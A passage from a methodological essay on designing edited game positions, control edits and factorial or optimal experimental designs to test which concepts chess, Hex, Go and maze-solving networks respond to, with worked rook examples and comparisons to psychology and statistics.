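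Suppose the edit adds a pawn on h6. If the earlier boards stay as they were, no legal move connects the last of them to the current position, and the network might respond to that inconsistency rather than to what the pawn does in the game. Adding the pawn to the earlier boards as well may make some of the recorded moves illegal. Leaving the history blank removes real information, such as the opponent's last move, which can help reveal a threat. Because every edit comes with a missing or impossible history, averaging over more puzzles doesn't remove this side effect.

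Jenner and colleagues tried filling Leela's history input with zeros, copies of the current board, or an invented but legal sequence of moves. The choice usually had little effect on Leela's output, but in some positions it had a large effect for reasons they could not identify. They therefore trained the network further until it behaved the same with or without a history, and then ran it without one. The retrained network plays as well as the original, and some attention heads they had already interpreted seemed to work as before. Retraining removes the confound, but the results describe a slightly different network from the one people play against.

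Sandmann and colleagues went back to the original network. They downloaded the game behind each puzzle to recover its real history, and gave each edited board the history of the unedited one. The edited board is still inconsistent with its history, so they repeated both the edit search and the patching in two other ways, once with the history of both boards filled with copies of the current position, and once with the retrained network. The results were qualitatively the same. Each set-up has a different flaw, so the history is unlikely to produce the overall pattern, although it could still matter in individual positions.

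### Do the cutoffs matter?

The same work gives some idea of how sensitive the method is to its settings. Sandmann and colleagues mainly studied 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ranks first at some middle layer but not in the final output. A 10% cutoff makes little sense for these puzzles because the correct move may start below it, as in one example where it starts at 5.8%. They instead required the correct move's log odds to fall by at least 1.0. They also capped the weak network's divergence at 0.2 and required the position to become worse by more than 0.1, whereas the filter that Jenner and colleagues describe only stops it from becoming much better.

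In 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles that the team could use, patching the third move's target square still lowered the log odds further than 95% of patches to randomly chosen squares did. So the exact cutoffs probably don't create the effect. But the team used the same weak network, so they did not test whether a different one would change the edits and the results.

The published descriptions also disagree slightly about the original settings. Jenner and colleagues give puzzle cutoffs of 10% for the probability the weak network assigns to the solver's moves and 50% for the opponent's reply. Cruz and, separately, Sandmann and colleagues built on the released code, and both give 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply.

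Sandmann and colleagues found a valid edit for 20,670 of the 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves (87.6%) and for 86.3% of the forgotten ones. They then excluded puzzles where the edited square was also the target of a move in the line, or where the third or a later move landed on the first move's target. This left 12,080 solved puzzles, about half of the original 23,601, which were already highly selected.

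### Scoring the side effects directly

Researchers can instead choose a target concept and list rival quantities. They compute all of these for every candidate edit, then keep the edit that changes the target and as few of the rivals as possible. For example, in the rook position from the first section, White has a rook on d1, and Black has an undefended bishop on d5 and a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. The target concept is the rook's attack on an undefended bishop, and each edit below removes it.

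| | Original | Rook to e1 | Add white pawn on d4 | Add black pawn on e6 | Black pawn from f7 to e6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook attacks an undefended bishop | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Rook's mobility | 9 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| White can give checkmate in one move | no | yes | no | no | no |
| White can give check | no | yes | no | no | no |
| White's legal moves | 17 | 20 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Material, White minus Black | +2 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
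| Rook stands on a file with no pawns | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rivals changed | – | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The two edits on the right leave the rook and bishop where they are and defend the bishop with a pawn. Moving the pawn from f7 to e6 changes none of the six rivals. The original and edited boards are an *isolating pair*, two positions that differ in the target concept but match on every rival quantity the experimenter has listed. Jenner and colleagues' program doesn't move pawns, so it would never produce this edit.

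But the pair isolates the concept only from the other quantities on the list. With the pawn gone from f7, Black's king has an escape square, so if the bishop left the d-file, a rook check on the back row would no longer be mate. The pawn on e6 also takes a square from the bishop. A strong network might well respond to either change. The researcher can add king escape squares and the bishop's mobility to the list and search again, but the next edit may change another quantity that isn't listed.

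Counting changes is also crude, because it treats one extra rook move like a missing queen. A more flexible score adds up the sizes of the changes:

S = Σᵢ wᵢ |qᵢ(x′) − qᵢ(x)| / sᵢ

Here x and x′ are the boards before and after the edit, qᵢ is a rival quantity, sᵢ is the typical size of a change in qᵢ, and wᵢ is a weight for how much qᵢ matters. The researcher must choose the weights, which are no less arbitrary than the cutoffs for the weak network.

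A ready-made list such as Stockfish's 93 concepts does not avoid the problem. It has nine versions of mobility: White's, Black's and the difference between them, each calculated for the midgame, the endgame and a blend of the two. If all concepts are weighted equally, one change in mobility could count up to nine times. Sandmann and colleagues note that the endgame versions of the queen and space terms are zero in every position, so they never differ between two boards.

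Computing time is a smaller obstacle, but not a trivial one. Sandmann and colleagues needed about 16 hours on a 24-core workstation to compute the 93 concepts for 10,000 positions and the results of all their legal moves, some 350,000 boards. At that speed, scoring 300 candidates for each of 22,500 puzzles would take about 13 days. Running a very small network on the same boards takes little computing by comparison, and Jenner and colleagues report that none of their experiments took more than a few hours on a fast graphics processor. However, the weak-network search produces thousands of edits with no record of which quantities they changed.

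A researcher could combine the two approaches by using the weak network to choose the edits and then computing the listed quantities only for the chosen pairs. For the 20,670 edits to solved puzzles, this would mean computing them for about 41,000 boards, which would take roughly two hours at the same speed. The researcher could then drop the worst pairs, or check whether the patching effect is smaller where few rivals changed. Some changes are known without any computing. For example, every edit that adds or removes a pawn changes the material balance, however little the weak network's output changes, and a matched control edit would have to change the material balance by the same amount.

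## What should a control edit keep the same?

A *control edit* has the same side effects as the test edit but does not change the target concept in the same way. If an agent responds to the test edit and not to the control, their shared side effects can't fully explain the response. If the agent responds equally to both, the target concept probably isn't needed to explain the response.

Medical trials use the same idea. Crump Lab's *Control* describes a test of an operation that tied off a chest artery to relieve heart pain. Surgeons treated a second group as similarly as possible but did not tie off the artery. Both groups reported the same drop in pain, so tying off the artery was not the cause, and doctors stopped performing the operation.

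For an edit to a game position, "as similarly as possible" can mean several things:

- **Size and kind of change.** If the test edit relocates a piece, the control should relocate one too. Removing a queen and relocating a king, both of which Litman used as controls for Maia-3, differ in what they do to material.
- **Location.** A network may respond more strongly to changes near a king or near the squares that its preferred move uses.
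- **Side effects.** The control should change mobility, material and the other rival quantities by the same amounts.
- **Effect on the best move.** If only the test edit spoils the best move, the network may respond to the loss of that move, whatever the reason for it.

A control rarely matches on all four, so the researcher has to decide which differences could plausibly explain the response.

### The rook goes to a1 instead

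In the rook position, moving the rook from d1 to e1 ends its attack on the undefended bishop on d5, raises its mobility from 9 to 12 and allows mate on e8. Moving it to a1 instead also ends the attack and raises its mobility to 12, with five squares along the row and seven up the file. The rook can still give check on the back row at a8, but the bishop on d5 would capture it. The first two columns below compare these boards. The other two add a white pawn on a6, first with the rook on d1 and then with the rook on a1.

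| | Rook e1 | Rook a1 | Rook d1, pawn a6 | Rook a1, pawn a6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook attacks an undefended bishop | no | no | yes | no |
| Rook's mobility | 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| White can give checkmate in one move | yes | no | no | no |
| White can give check | yes | yes | no | no |
| White's legal moves | 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Material, White minus Black | +2 | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| Rook stands on a file with no pawns | yes | yes | yes | no |

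The boards with the rook on e1 and a1 differ only in the available mate, so they are an isolating pair for the mate on this list. In the earlier weighted sum, the attack added a and the mate added b. If the extra mobility and the possible check together add m, the two edits change the value by

Δv(e1) = b − a + m

Δv(a1) = −a + m

and subtracting the second from the first leaves b. If the value rises by 0.3 with the rook on e1 and falls by 0.4 with the rook on a1, the mate is worth 0.7. Both edits also make the capture on d5 impossible, so the loss of that move can't explain the difference between them.

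The rook's square still differs, and a network might rate a position higher because the rook is near the centre. Moving Black's pawn from h7 to h6 on both boards tests this. The king can then escape to h7, so neither board has a mate in one, but the rooks are still on e1 and a1. If the network still rates the board with the rook on e1 much higher, the mate was not the main reason for the original gap.

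The a1 control isolates the mate but not the attack on the bishop, because neither board has that attack. The a6 pawn solves this by blocking the rook on a1, so the rook's mobility drops to 9 and it can't give check on a8. The rook on d1 is unaffected and also has 9 moves. These two boards match on mobility, mate, check, legal moves and material, but only the first has the attack, so they isolate it if no other quantities need to match.

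The last row of the table does not match, because the rook on a1 now has a pawn on its file. Adding a black pawn on d6 to both boards fixes this. Each rook then has a pawn on its file, and the other rows still match. The new pawn stands behind the bishop and doesn't defend it, since black pawns capture downwards.

Two remaining differences are not in the table. The rook is on a different square, and from a1 it defends the pawn on a6, which is two steps from promotion. A strong network could well rate a position higher for having a rook behind such a pawn.

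### Scattered pieces and shuffled cells in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling empty cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board with an unbroken chain wins. Pieces never move and nobody captures them, so a researcher can generate test boards more freely than in chess. Players know several useful patterns, called templates. The simplest is the *bridge*, two pieces of one colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player fills the other and connects the pieces.

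Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested whether an agent trained with AlphaZero's method had learned nine such concepts on a 9×9 board. For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards to train and test linear probes. To make a board with the concept, they placed the template somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For boards without it, they scattered the template's pieces at random and kept the other statistics the same.

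Scattering keeps the number of pieces the same, so a probe can't succeed by counting them. But it changes much more than the template. Scattered pieces will often end up far apart, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting whether two pieces of the same colour are close together. Moving one piece of the bridge by a single cell would be a stricter control.

The team's second control concerned the probe. They moved the contents of every cell to another cell, using the same mapping for every board, and trained new probes on the network's activations for these shuffled boards. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. The team subtracted probe accuracy on the shuffled boards from probe accuracy on the real ones and called the difference *selectivity*.

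Selectivity was high for concepts on boards where the template was already connected to the player's edges, and slightly lower where it was not. For two patterns along the edges of the board, the probes were accurate but selectivity was low. The team suggests that a probe can detect these patterns easily because they have so few configurations. Accuracy alone would have looked like stronger evidence that the network had learned them.

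The team also built 100 boards per concept to test whether the agent uses the concepts when it plays. On each board for a useful template, the player's pieces connect the template to both edges, and the opponent's pieces reach up to it from the other two sides. If the opponent enters a bridge, the agent must reply in the other cell or lose. By the end of training, the agent could use all the useful templates to win. It did worse on cells that cannot affect the result. A player should never fill these cells, but the agent did so in about a quarter of the tests.

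The boards are forced because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so an agent may ignore a winning move when another move also wins. In one position the team examined, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. It also passed fewer tests on boards without the opponent's threat, which the team attribute to its taking longer routes to victory. Failing a test on one of those boards would not show that the agent lacked the concept.

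However, forcing the reply adds the same confound to every test of a useful template, because the opponent is always about to connect. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that all these concepts could be read as "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain". An agent that knows nothing about bridges but always fills the cell its opponent needs would pass the bridge test.

They offer two replies. The first is that the agent performed somewhat differently on different concepts. The second is that the agent would still have to use the template as part of interrupting the chain. The first reply is weak because they also say that performance was similar across concepts, and the templates differ in size and in the number of moves needed. The second assumes what the test was meant to show, at least for a simple bridge where one obvious cell stops the opponent.

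The confound is also hard to remove, because Hex has no draws. Completing your own chain and making the opponent's chain impossible are the same event, so no edit can keep one and remove the other. A researcher could use boards where the template is useful but not yet decisive. The agent would then have other reasonable moves, though, so its choice would be harder to interpret. The team also did not test whether the agent misplays a template on the same boards where its network fails to recognise it.

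### Negatives that share a history

Scattering the pieces of a template changes many things about the board at once. An alternative is to take two boards from almost the same sequence of moves. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, use such boards to test explanations of why the engine Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each explanation is a *motif*, a yes/no property of a position written as a short computer program. A good motif should be true of positions that follow the better move and false of positions that follow the worse one.

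A motif can easily pass that comparison for bad reasons. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the two groups perfectly, because the pawn ends up there after one move and not after the other, but it hardly explains the advantage. So they add *nearby negatives*, which are positions from a line that begins with the better move but where, late in the line, the favoured player chooses a weaker move that loses the advantage. The resulting position shares all its earlier moves with a good continuation and differs only in the last move by each side. The pawn is still on d6, so the motif is still true, but the advantage is gone.

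The researchers test each motif on eight positive positions, eight ordinary negatives and eight nearby negatives, and the motif's score is the lowest of the three accuracies. When they asked language models directly for motifs, Anthropic's Fable 5 proposed that White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proposed that White has bishops on c1 and g2. Both motifs fitted the examples the models had seen, but they were also true of every nearby negative, so they scored zero. The researchers' method, which collects motifs that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, raised Fable 5's average score from 3.1% to 29.6%.

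Nearby negatives rule out explanations based on anything settled before the last two moves, such as most of the pawn structure. They also rule out material, because neither ending contains a capture or promotion. All the boards have the same player to move, and the researchers discard those with a check or an obvious tactic.

But the last two moves can still change mobility, king safety and longer-term threats together, and the design doesn't match the boards on any of these. A motif about mobility could pass the test because mobility changes along with whatever gives the advantage. As Press and Golubev point out, the test also concerns Stockfish's evaluations, not its internal computation. A researcher could still use their boards to study a network by running it on both endings and checking which listed quantities differ.

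### One extra stone in Go

Interpretability work on Leela Zero, an open-source Go network, used pairs of boards that differ in an even more specific way. In Go, a *ladder* is a chase in which each attacking move forces a reply, until the fleeing stones reach the edge of the board and are captured. The chase fails if the defender already has a stone on the path, called a *ladder breaker*.

For each ladder, the dataset has one board with a breaker and one without. The ladder's position and length and the breaker's position vary from pair to pair, but Black is always the attacker and always moves next. Over 50 pairs, the network's average log probability for continuing the ladder was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%.

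The breaker board also has an extra stone for the defender, which could make the whole area less attractive to Black. An extra stone at a similar distance but off the ladder's path would be a suitable control. It would keep the number of stones and their rough location the same while leaving the ladder intact.

Another kind of control showed that one of the network's 256 channels responds to something about the breaker whether or not there is a ladder to break. Patching this channel in the first five layers, from the board with a breaker into the board without one, produced 79.9% of the full effect on the ladder move. In the control, one black stone was in a different place, so that the board no longer had a ladder. The channel's activations looked almost the same, even though the network's preferred moves changed completely. Other parts of the network must therefore supply the rest of what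 is needed to recognise a broken ladder.

### One bishop and two chess problems

Psychologists used a matched pair of chess positions to study human players well before anyone edited positions to study chess networks. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested whether seeing a familiar solution stops a player from finding a better one. In their main problem, White can win with a smothered mate, a well-known five-move sequence in which a knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. White can also mate in three moves by a less familiar route.

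The control version moves one black bishop from c6 to h5. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) explains that the bishop then guards f7, the square the knight needs, so the smothered mate no longer works, but the three-move mate still does. Both boards have the same pieces and the same best solution, and the players' task was to find the shortest win.

| Skill level | Found the short mate with both solutions available | Found it with only the short mate available |
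|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 100% | not tested |
| International Master | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

The Candidate Masters did no better with the distraction than average players did without it. If the researchers had used only the first board, they could not have told whether the experts missed the short mate because the familiar mate distracted them or because the short one was too hard for them.

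The edit has side effects here too. It gives Black a new defence, since the bishop can now drop back from h5 to g6 to protect the king. The defence fails because White mates on g7, but a careful player has to consider it. If anything, this makes the control problem harder, so it can't explain why the players did better on it.

The order of the problems is more of a concern. The experts saw the control only after failing to find the short mate on the first board, so practice might have helped them. In a later experiment, reported in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave each version to a separate group and recorded the players' eye movements. Again, nobody given the first board found the short mate, and everybody given the control did. The players with both solutions available said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning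 to the squares of the smothered mate. Seeing the first board first seems to have slowed players down. Those who had seen it took 78 seconds to solve the control, compared with 37 seconds for a similar group who had not.

The result from one pair of boards could still be due to some peculiarity of the bishop's move. Bilalić and colleagues therefore made five more pairs with different tactics, in which they disabled the familiar solution by moving or replacing other pieces. One problem was too easy to reveal differences between the experts. On the other four, Candidate Masters found the best solution 35% of the time when the familiar one was available, and all those who missed it found it on the matched board. These edits have different side effects, so a single side effect is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

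Every control in these studies removed the familiar solution, so they don't show whether the pattern alone distracts players or whether it has to work. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, used positions where the familiar move was still possible but was a blunder. All of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and both groups gradually turned their attention away from it. A familiar move apparently has to look good enough to keep a player's attention. It can be worth testing a network with both kinds of control too, one that removes the pattern and one that keeps it but makes it useless.

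### Matching one quantity can unmatch another

The main objection to control edits is that matching two positions on one quantity often creates a mismatch on another. Adding the a6 pawn equalised the rook's mobility but gave one rook a pawn to defend and a pawn on its file. Correcting those mismatches requires further edits, which have their own side effects.

Researchers in other fields know the problem well. Breaugh and Arnold (2007), in *Controlling Nuisance Variables by Using a Matched-Groups Design*, list "systematic unmatching" among three major limitations of studies that compare matched groups of people. Psycholinguists had complained about it decades earlier, because they need lists of words that differ in one property but match on length, frequency and much else. In the subtitle of *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance* (1981), Cutler asks whether anyone will still be able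 to run a psycholinguistic experiment in 1990. Software can now search for well-matched sets of words, but only among those a language already has, whereas a chess researcher can at least construct new positions.

A control does not have to match everything, however, as long as the researcher can list the remaining differences and vary them separately. In the a6 pair, these were the rook's square and its defence of the pawn. To measure their effect, one can build a second pair that has the same two differences but no hanging bishop. Starting from the boards with pawns on a6 and d6, move Black's pawn from f7 to e6 on both, so that it defends the bishop. This gives four boards:

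| | Bishop undefended | Bishop defended by e6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rook on d1 | attack on a hanging bishop | attack on a defended bishop |
| Rook on a1 | no attack | no attack |

Let D be the network's value with the rook on d1 minus its value with the rook on a1. If D is the same in both columns, the network's preference doesn't depend on the bishop being undefended. If D is much larger in the left column, the rook's square and the a6 pawn can't easily explain the extra amount, since both are the same in the right column. The legal capture on d5 can't explain it either, because the rook on d1 can capture the bishop in both columns, although capturing it in the right column loses the rook.

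The subtraction is exact only if the remaining differences have the same effect in both columns, and they may not. Moving the pawn from f7 also gives Black's king an escape square, which could make the rook less dangerous on one square than on the other. The researcher can test this, for example, by opening an escape square on h7 in both columns or by building similar pairs with the rook and pawn on different files. If the result holds across several changes with different side effects, any one side effect becomes a less plausible explanation.

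Each additional yes/no difference doubles the number of boards needed to test every combination, from four to eight to sixteen. With more than a few differences, it is usually more practical to choose a smaller set of edits and solve for several effects at once.

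## How can several edits separate quantities that change together?

An edit that changes three quantities at once gives one equation with three unknown effects. Edits that change the same quantities in different proportions give more equations, and with enough of them a researcher can solve for each effect. In the same way, a shopper could work out the prices of apples and pears from receipts that list only the number of each bought and the total paid. But if every receipt has twice as many apples as pears, the shopper can't work out the two prices, however many receipts there are.

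### Three squares for one rook

In the rook position, White's rook on d1 attacks an undefended bishop on d5. Suppose a researcher lists three quantities: whether the rook attacks an undefended bishop (1 or 0), the rook's mobility, and whether White can give mate in one move (1 or 0). Each edit has a *change vector*, which records how much it changes each quantity from the original board. In addition to the earlier moves to a1 and e1, the researcher tries moving the rook to f1, where White's king and f2 pawn limit it to five moves.

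| Rook moved to | Attack | Mobility | Mate in one | Change in value (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | −1 | −4 | 0 | −2.4 |
| a1 | −1 | +3 | 0 | −1.7 |
| e1 | −1 | +3 | +1 | +3.3 |

The responses in the last column are invented to show the arithmetic and do not come from any network. The method treats each response as a weighted sum of the changes:

Δv = w₁ × Δattack + w₂ × Δmobility + w₃ × Δmate

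With only a1 and e1, the researcher can find the weight of the mate by subtraction, as in the last section. But both edits lower the attack by 1 and raise mobility by 3, so all they reveal about the other two weights is that

−w₁ + 3w₂ = −1.7

A network with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.1 fits this equation. So does one that gives mobility no weight (w₁ = 1.7, w₂ = 0), and so does one that gives the attack no weight and penalizes rook mobility (w₁ = 0, w₂ ≈ −0.57). Attack and mobility are *aliased* in this pair of edits, meaning that they change in a fixed proportion, so these edits cannot separate their effects. Statisticians also call this complete confounding. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, attributes the calculated effect in such a case to one factor, the other, or some mixture of the two.

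The move to f1 breaks the proportion, because it removes the attack and lowers mobility. The researcher can now solve for all three weights:

1. Subtract the a1 equation from the e1 equation: w₃ = 3.3 + 1.7 = 5.
2. Subtract the f1 equation from the a1 equation: 7w₂ = −1.7 + 2.4 = 0.7, so w₂ = 0.1.
3. Put w₂ into the a1 equation: −w₁ + 0.3 = −1.7, so w₁ = 2.

For any number of edits and quantities, the change vectors form the rows of a matrix X, and the equations become

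Xw = r

where w holds the weights and r the responses. Separating k quantities needs at least k edits with *linearly independent* change vectors, which means that no vector is a sum of multiples of the others. Thousands of edits that all have the change vectors of a1 and e1 still count as two. The condition also covers cases that are harder to spot than a fixed proportion between two quantities, such as a quantity whose changes always equal the sum of two others. A researcher who wants only one weight may need fewer edits, as with the mate above.

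Geneticists use the same algebra in multivariable Mendelian randomization, which treats natural genetic variants somewhat like edits. Many variants that alter one blood lipid also alter others, so it is hard to find one that changes only LDL cholesterol, for example. *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations* (2023) therefore requires variants that explain independent variation in each lipid. In *Extending the MR‐Egger method for multivariable Mendelian randomization*, the equation for each variant has an extra term for the variant's effects through routes not on the list. The rook equations have no such term, so using them assumes that the list is complete.

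### An unlisted check

Three independent edits and three weights always give an exact solution, whatever the responses are, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. The researcher's list leaves out whether White can give check, for instance. The rook can give check from a1 and e1 but not from d1 or f1. Here is a second set of weights, for a network that ignores mobility and responds to checks:

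| | Attack | Mobility | Check | Mate in one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from the three-edit solution | 2 | 0.1 | – | 5 |
| Weights of the other network | 2.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 5 |

Both produce exactly −2.4, −1.7 and +3.3. Only the weight of the mate is the same in both, because having the rook on a1 rather than e1 doesn't change whether a check is available.

Moving the rook up the file to d3 separates the two explanations. From there it still attacks the bishop and still can't give check or mate, but its mobility rises from 9 to 11. The first set of weights predicts that the value will rise by 0.2, and the second predicts no change. If the value fell, both would be wrong.

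Adding more edits averages out the effect of a quantity the researcher didn't list only if the rules of the game don't link it to the listed ones. A rook with more open squares usually also has more checks, attacks and ways to defend, so the weight for mobility tends to include the effects of any of these the researcher didn't list.

### Quantities that almost always change together

Two quantities can also be so close to aliased that small errors ruin the solution. Suppose the researcher had moved the rook to h3 instead of f1. The change vector is then (−1, +2, 0), which is independent of the other two but very close to the one for a1. With weights of 2, 0.1 and 5, the response would be −1.8. If every measured response may be off by up to 0.1, the researcher could arrive at any of these values:

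| Edits | Weight of mobility (true value 0.1) | Weight of the attack (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| f1, a1, e1 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| h3, a1, e1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

With h3, the researcher can't even be sure that the network favors mobility. Sampling an agent's moves, or averaging over positions that differ in ways the researcher hasn't listed, can easily produce errors of this size.

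Peli and Alex faced this problem in a 2023 study of a maze-solving agent, a mouse trained on mazes with cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Peli and Alex wanted to know which distances predict its choice at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Of 10,000 runs, 5,239 had such a square, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of those.

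The number of steps from that square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them were correlated at 0.886. This made the variance of each estimated weight more than four and a half times what it would be without the correlation, so the error bars were about twice as wide. The weights of other distances changed sign depending on which distances were included. For example, more steps from the cheese to the corner predicted a *lower* chance of getting the cheese when that distance was used alone, but a *higher* chance when it was used with five others. Peli and Alex kept only the three distances whose weights did not change sign: steps to the cheese, straight-line distance to the cheese, and straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. These predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

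The straight-line distance to the cheese was of particular interest because an agent that simply discounts later rewards should respond only to the number of steps. Dropping the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy slightly in the first set of runs and not at all in a second set of 10,000, so the evidence that it matters is weak.

The evidence is better for the number of steps. Peli and Alex moved walls by hand to lengthen the path while keeping every straight-line distance the same, and they report that this reliably made the mouse less likely to head for the cheese. This edit has a change vector of (+n, 0), which randomly generated mazes rarely provide. However, they give no counts for these edits, and they found it harder to change the straight-line distance alone. Where one quantity can be changed alone, a few dozen such edits are probably more useful than another 10,000 ordinary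 mazes.

### When effects do not add up

A weighted sum assumes that a quantity has the same effect whatever else is on the board. That can't be quite right for an output with a maximum. Spinnato, for example, converts an engine's score s, in hundredths of a pawn, into White's probability of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 s))

An advantage of three pawns raises the probability from 50% to 75%. Another three pawns raise it to 90%, and three more to 96%. In the rook position, a mate in one may bring the value so close to its maximum that an attack on the bishop hardly changes it. If saturation is the only problem, fitting the weights to the log odds of p solves it, since the log odds are proportional to s.

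Saturation may explain an odd result in Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*. They took about 530,000 positions from grandmaster games, removed each piece except the kings in turn and recorded how much the evaluation by Stockfish 17 changed. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, had estimated piece values in another way, by fitting a linear model that predicts the results of AlphaZero's games from the difference in the number of each piece. With a pawn set to 1, the values are:

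| | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the piece | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |
| Linear model of AlphaZero's games | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |

The two methods roughly agree on knights and bishops, but removal makes a queen look worth little more than half its usual value. Tang and colleagues suspect that Stockfish's scores follow the chances of winning, so that once a side has lost a bishop's worth of material, further losses barely change the score. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern well. Comparing a "queen edit" with a "bishop edit" on this scale would underestimate the queen.

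Weights can also differ between positions. Tang and colleagues trained a network to predict the effect of removing a piece, and it values a black bishop on g7 at 4.5 pawns in one position and 9.5 in another. White's pawns block the bishop's diagonal in the first position, while the bishop takes part in an attack in the second. Even the weights in Stockfish's old hand-written terms change with the phase of the game, as McGrath and colleagues describe.

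Pooling edits from many positions gives an average weight that may not be correct for any of them. If mobility adds 0.3 in half of the positions and subtracts 0.1 in the rest, the average is 0.1. It is safer to apply the full set of edits to each position, solve for that position's weights, and then check how much the weights vary across positions.

### Four boards and an interaction

Two quantities *interact* when the effect of one depends on the other. The standard way to measure this is a *2×2 factorial design*, which uses four boards: one with neither of two changes, one with each change alone, and one with both. If y₀₀, y₁₀, y₀₁ and y₁₁ are the network's outputs on those boards, the interaction is

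(y₁₁ − y₀₁) − (y₁₀ − y₀₀)

or the effect of the first change when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. If the effects simply add, the result is zero. The four boards in the last section, with the rook on d1 or a1 and the bishop defended or not, were a design of this kind, and the comparison of D between the columns measured the interaction.

In that example, the interaction was the target concept itself, since a hanging bishop under attack requires both an attack and a lack of defenders. Whether something counts as an interaction depends on what the researcher puts on the list. *The marginality principle revisited* describes the statistician Dennis Lindley's example of a crop that yields 3 or 5 depending only on the second of two factors. If the second factor is replaced with whether the two original factors are at different levels, the same four yields show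 only an interaction, with no separate effect of either factor. Litman leaves open a similar question about Maia-3, whether its fork feature is more than the sum of its parts.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Two advantages of three pawns each add up exactly in Spinnato's s, but in win probability they have an interaction of 0.90 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.50 = −0.10. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that rescaling can remove some interactions but not others. If one change raises the output when made alone but lowers it when the other change has already been made, no order-preserving rescaling will make the effects add. Such an interaction is much stronger evidence that the network combines the two quantities.

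Interactions also take more data to measure than main effects. A main effect can be averaged over both halves of the design, whereas an interaction is the difference between the effects in the two halves, so its variance is four times as large. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* gives the same figure, four times as many observations, as a rule of thumb.

Often the rules of the game forbid one of the four boards. White can't have a mate in one without also having a check, so crossing "check available" with "mate available" leaves one cell empty. The boards with the rook on f1, a1 and e1 fill the other three. Comparing e1 with a1 gives the effect of a mate plus any interaction between mate and check, and no legal board can separate the two effects. This matters for the claim that the network computes mate and check separately and adds them, but not for a claim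 about how it values mates in real positions, where a check is always available too.

Mazes without loops are worse, because the smallest valid edit closes one connection and opens another:

| | Second connection stays closed | Second connection opened |
|---|---|---|
| **First connection stays open** | original maze | maze has a loop |
| **First connection closed** | maze falls into two parts | valid maze |

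Of the four mazes that could result from making or not making each change, only the one with neither change and the one with both are valid, so the effect of closing the first connection can't be separated from the effect of opening the second. A researcher can close the same connection and open a different one, but comparing the two edits only shows how the effects of the two openings differ.

### Designs for factors that cannot vary freely

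Engineers and farm researchers have long faced too many combinations to test, or combinations they can't run. A *fractional factorial design* uses a chosen subset of the combinations. With three yes/no changes, for example, a researcher could use four boards instead of eight: the three with exactly one change and the one with all three.

NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, shows the drawback of this saving. In this design, the estimate for the third change is the sum of its own effect and the interaction between the first two. That is fine if the interaction is small, but in chess it may well be large. For example, if the first two changes add pieces that threaten mate only together, an unrelated third change would look important.

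Larger fractions cause less trouble. Six possible changes give 64 boards, 32 of which have an odd number of changes. *Optimal designs for K-factor two-level models with first-order interactions* (2018) shows that these 32 estimate single effects and interactions between pairs as well per board as the full set, assuming that larger groups of changes do not interact. This fraction excludes the boards with no changes and with all six, so it can still be used if the rules forbid those two. However, games more often forbid a particular pair of changes than a particular number of them.

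*Mixture designs* deal with factors that must add up to a fixed total. NIST's *What is a mixture design?* gives the example of steel, in which the shares of iron, copper, nickel and chromium must sum to 100%, so raising one share means lowering at least one other. A loop-free maze has a similar constraint because its number of connections is fixed. In both cases, the experimenter compares whole blends to learn what happens when one ingredient replaces another. If only some inputs have a fixed total, a researcher can combine a mixture model for those with an ordinary model for the rest, according to *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025).

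Optimal designs are the most useful of these methods for games. The researcher lists every edit that the rules allow, states which weights to estimate and how many edits to use, and has a computer choose the set. Montgomery, Loredo and colleagues, in *Experimental designs for constrained regions*, call computer-generated designs a logical alternative when constraints rule out some combinations. One popular criterion, *D-optimality*, picks the edits that maximize the determinant |X′X|, where X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The determinant is zero if the columns of X are linearly dependent, and a larger value means smaller errors in the weights overall. For the rook:

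| Edits | \|X′X\| |
|---|---|
| h3, a1, e1 | 1 |
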